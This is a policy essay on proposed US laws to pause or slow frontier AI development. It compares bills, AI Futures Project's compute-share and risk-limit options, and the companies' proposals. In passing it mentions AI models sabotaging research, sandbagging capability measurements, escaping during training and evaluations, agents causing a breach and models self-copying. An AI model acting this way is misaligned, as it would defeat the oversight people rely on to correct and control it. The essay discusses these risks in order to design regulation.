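Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said this contradicted the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could answer that its draft was meant to be that law, but the draft may not have been strong enough. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called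 the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

That bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, grew out of a June discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft relied on audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws stricter than the federal rules. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several proposals before Congress.

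### Four ways to slow every developer down

Both bills deal with one dangerous model at a time. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wanted rules that would slow the whole American industry. It published four options in the week after the letter and called them tentative. All four need auditors with extensive access to the companies, and the group thinks the government could impose the simplest one with almost no preparation.

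#### A temporary halt

Every frontier developer could use its computing power only for external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers. Chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. Auditors would check that no machine was training or testing new models and that the customers were real.

Developers would most likely evade the halt by generating large amounts of training data before it began. A company could also sell its model's output to a friendly firm that filtered it and sold it back as training data. AI Futures Project therefore proposes prohibiting developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply, so progress would not stop entirely.

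A strict version of this rule would partly defeat its purpose, because it would allow only external inference and so prevent a developer from testing new safeguards internally, which is the work that would justify restarting. AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, but admits that auditors would find it hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable.

#### Minimum shares of computing power

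The second option lets some research continue. Developers would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and would publish the code and results of that research. They could use the remaining 5% as they liked.

Publication is meant to spare auditors from judging whether an experiment was really about safety, which would be impossible. They would check only whether the company had published it. A developer that used its safety share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. Companies could withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's design, and the auditors would rule on requests to withhold more. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the arrangements work.

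Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Before the rule, it uses 40,000 for customers and 60,000 for research, including 50,000 for a 60-day training run. The last row shows how long the same run would take with every chip left after the minimum shares.

| | Before the rule | Temporary halt | Shares of 70% and 5% | Shares of 70% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 40,000 | 100,000, or idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |
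| Published safety research | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Everything else | 60,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Length of the run | 60 days | No run | 120 days | 600 days |

At the full shares, the company would need nearly 20 months for a run that used to take two, and would have no chips left for smaller experiments, so in practice it would train a smaller model. Some of the published safety work would also help capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that this would be worth another 5% of the total, or 5,000 chips here.

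The customer share is the easiest to abuse. If 5% of the computing a company reported as customer sales were really research, it would have 3,500 research chips on top of the 5,000 it was allowed, an increase of 70%. Auditors would therefore have to verify a very large number of customers quite accurately. The rule also allows more chips for research as a company grows, because 5% of 200,000 chips is 10,000. The government would need to measure capabilities regularly and raise the minimum shares if models kept improving too fast. That would give developers a reason to train their models to do badly on the measurements.

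#### Only older models for AI research

Under the proposed rule, developers could train new models but could not use them for AI research until about nine months after training ended. In December 2026, for example, staff could have used only models finished by March for that research. AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this rule or the minimum shares.

This option targets the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would barely affect a developer whose new models were only slightly better at research than the old ones, so people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have little reason to oppose it. It would also delay a very capable model's first opportunity to sabotage research or shape its successor. Customers would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give the public more warning of what was coming.

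Auditors would have to read records of how a company's staff used its models and decide which tasks counted as AI research. The obvious way to evade the rule is to relabel those tasks. If the rule exempts safety work, a researcher can describe an attempt to improve a model's reasoning as a test of its reliability. A company might also keep training an old model and claim that it was still the same model. AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them too much, though this would hinder safety research somewhat.

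#### A limit on risk

AI Futures Project considers its last option the best in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the probability that a company's work over a given upcoming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay under a limit, such as 1% a month.

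This rule would reward companies for anything that made their work safer. A developer could continue development if it chose a less efficient design whose reasoning people could follow, or paid for better monitoring. The other three options would slow the developer down whether or not it took these steps.

The suggested limit is high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 30% in a year and 40% in 17 months. AI Futures Project chose the figure because it thinks the risk would be about 75% without any limit, and that the United States could not go much slower without losing its lead over China. It notes, for comparison, that American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

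Nobody knows how to estimate such a risk reliably. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%, the plain average is 1.33% and the company must slow down. Without the third assessor, the average is 0.5% and it may continue. A company trying to evade the rule would therefore most likely give the assessors reassuring evidence and lobby against the pessimistic ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at AI Futures Project, later criticized case-by-case regulation on similar grounds. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

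The group's members disagreed about whether to start slowing aggressively in the summer of 2026. They were confident that doing so would be right once AI could fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that ranged from 2027 to 2030. They all wanted trials straight away, because a government that has never checked a company's chips is unlikely to do it well in an emergency.

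### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's proposals changed considerably over six months. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but he did not propose giving it power over training.

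In September, he wrote that the industry needed to slow down. The Straits Times reported his fear that AI agents acting together could seize "the entire internet" within a year, perhaps within six months. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: independent evaluators embedded in each company, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to embed evaluators whatever others did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators.

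An embedded evaluator could answer many of the questions outsiders had about the 2026 pauses, such as whether a run had really stopped. According to Mowshowitz, neither company had given evaluators access to everything an employee can see. He thought the companies were still doing something useful, but had found that full access was awkward and exposed their trade secrets. This problem is predictable when each company interprets its own promise, and a law could settle it by listing the systems an evaluator may enter.

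The essay of 30 November, in which Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, contained five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access like that of employees.
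4. A new frontier model could not help to build a more capable one for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable models unless their safeguards met a matching standard.

The last principle comes closest to a legal power to pause training. It resembles the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would bind every American developer at once, which removes Anthropic's main objection to being bound. Amodei offered an outline rather than a bill, and he did not specify the capability levels or standards on which much of the effect would depend.

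Amodei called the waiting period a "control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). His proposed wait is much longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait but much shorter than AI Futures Project's. A model that finished training on 1 March could start helping to develop its successor on 30 April or 30 May under Amodei's rule, and on 1 December under a nine-month rule. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

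The essay also contradicted Anthropic's October draft on several points. Amodei now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. He also wanted the law to cover training, and he no longer limited intervention to imminent disasters. Bullock, who had been fairly kind about the draft, now observed that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did little of what the essay proposed. He suggested writing the bill Amodei had described and seeing whether Anthropic backed it.

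### What Altman asked for

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal later the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold.

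OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and will publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

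A shared measure would be useful because most thresholds in company policies rely on private tests that cannot be compared. But perplexity mainly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and OpenAI's models escaped during reinforcement learning and evaluations. The first threshold should therefore depend on more than perplexity, and OpenAI wants it to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

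The proposal would create a shared industry standard but give no official the power to stop anyone. OpenAI had gone further on another occasion, when it wanted an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Only an agreement with a way to check compliance would solve that problem.

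### The case against a power to pause

Opponents' first objection is that China might not pause. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, so a year-long halt that China ignored could hand the most powerful technology in the world to an authoritarian government. The lead is also hard to measure. If American officials believed it was eight months when it was four, they might learn of their mistake only after a Chinese developer had moved ahead. Laws are slow to change, and a regulator that has declared a model unsafe will be reluctant to reverse itself because of a rival's progress.

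AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and use algorithms discovered in the United States, so China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It adds that American companies are poorly protected against theft by governments. If they race ahead, China could steal the best model soon after it is finished, while a pause spent on security might leave the United States with a larger lead.

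Amodei wants to widen the American lead over China first. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to stop Chinese users from renting computing power in foreign data centres. The plan is coherent, but it depends on enforcement that has often been weak. On these estimates, competition with China is a strong argument against a long American halt but a poor one against a wait of 60 or 90 days, during which companies can still sell the new model and use the old one for research.

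Good evidence supports the worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Anthropic wrote a bill on when the government may stop the company, and its draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, although the pay could not depend on the results. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules only companies with large legal teams can handle let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. The Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue test protects small companies at first, but a company that grew past it would face the full burden just as it began to threaten the leaders.

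Weak rules can also make companies less careful. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might do only what the rules require, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Mowshowitz, who supports regulation, notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He expects less careful companies to treat federal risk reports as paperwork.

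Reason also reported concerns that the Kill Switch Act was a hasty reaction to a single incident. However, the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

Thierer's warning that officials would probably misuse such a power deserves more weight because the government used a similar power badly against Fable 5 in June. Le Pogam complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A government could use a broad power against a company that had criticised the president, or threaten to use it in order to win concessions on another issue.

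The proposals offer different protections against abuse. Requiring a judge's approval makes a politically motivated order harder to obtain, but may take too long when a model is copying itself to other computers. Rules on computing shares apply equally to every frontier developer, so a government cannot easily use them to punish one. Limits on risk are the most vulnerable to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A reasonable compromise would let officials stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor Anthropic's draft includes such a provision.

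The last objection is that people would lose some of AI's benefits. OpenAI credits AI with speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. If a better model would lead to a drug a year sooner, some patients would die because of a year's pause, and nobody would be able to identify them. Reason compares the risk to what happened to the American drone industry, which in its view lost out because regulators demanded years of approvals. People would lose much less from a pause on new training than from the withdrawal of existing models, but they would still lose something. The benefits of caution are as hard to see as these losses.

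### The case for stopping everywhere

Some critics think all these proposals are too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar argues that people should not build something too powerful to control, at any speed.

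The case for a halt in every country is stronger than for one in the United States alone, because a worldwide halt addresses the objection about China. It also avoids the hardest problem with AI Futures Project's limit on risk. If nobody can tell in advance whether a model will be dangerous, a regulator that approves models one by one is guessing, and a wrong guess could do irreversible harm. Under a general ban on training above a certain size, inspectors would only have to find out whether someone is training a large model.

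AI Futures Project estimates that the United States can gain at most a year or so of time by slowing down alone, but that an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. That might be long enough to develop reliable ways of controlling AI, while a few months almost certainly would not be.

But at least one other powerful country would have to agree and accept inspections. Without preparation, each side might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it was complying, which would cut patients, businesses and researchers off from models they already use. Secret data centres would remain a danger. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, both countries might have huge numbers of chips ready and start the fastest race yet.

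Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz pointed out that only the first of these reasons depends on other countries continuing to develop AI. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone took part. The answer matters because a company that would oppose even a universal pause has little reason to help build the means of enforcing one.

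### What companies and governments agreed to

In September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported, and dismissed those calling for a slowdown as "negative forces". He has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Companies can still pause voluntarily, but given his remarks, he is unlikely to sign a law requiring them to, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

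On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking voluntary promises is enough to put the public at risk.

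The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have promised each other even less. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China-US AI Dialogue. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. As announced, the arrangement commits them to talking but doesn't limit what either may train. The incident channel could still help in an emergency, for example if an American model attacked Chinese computers and Beijing needed to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it.
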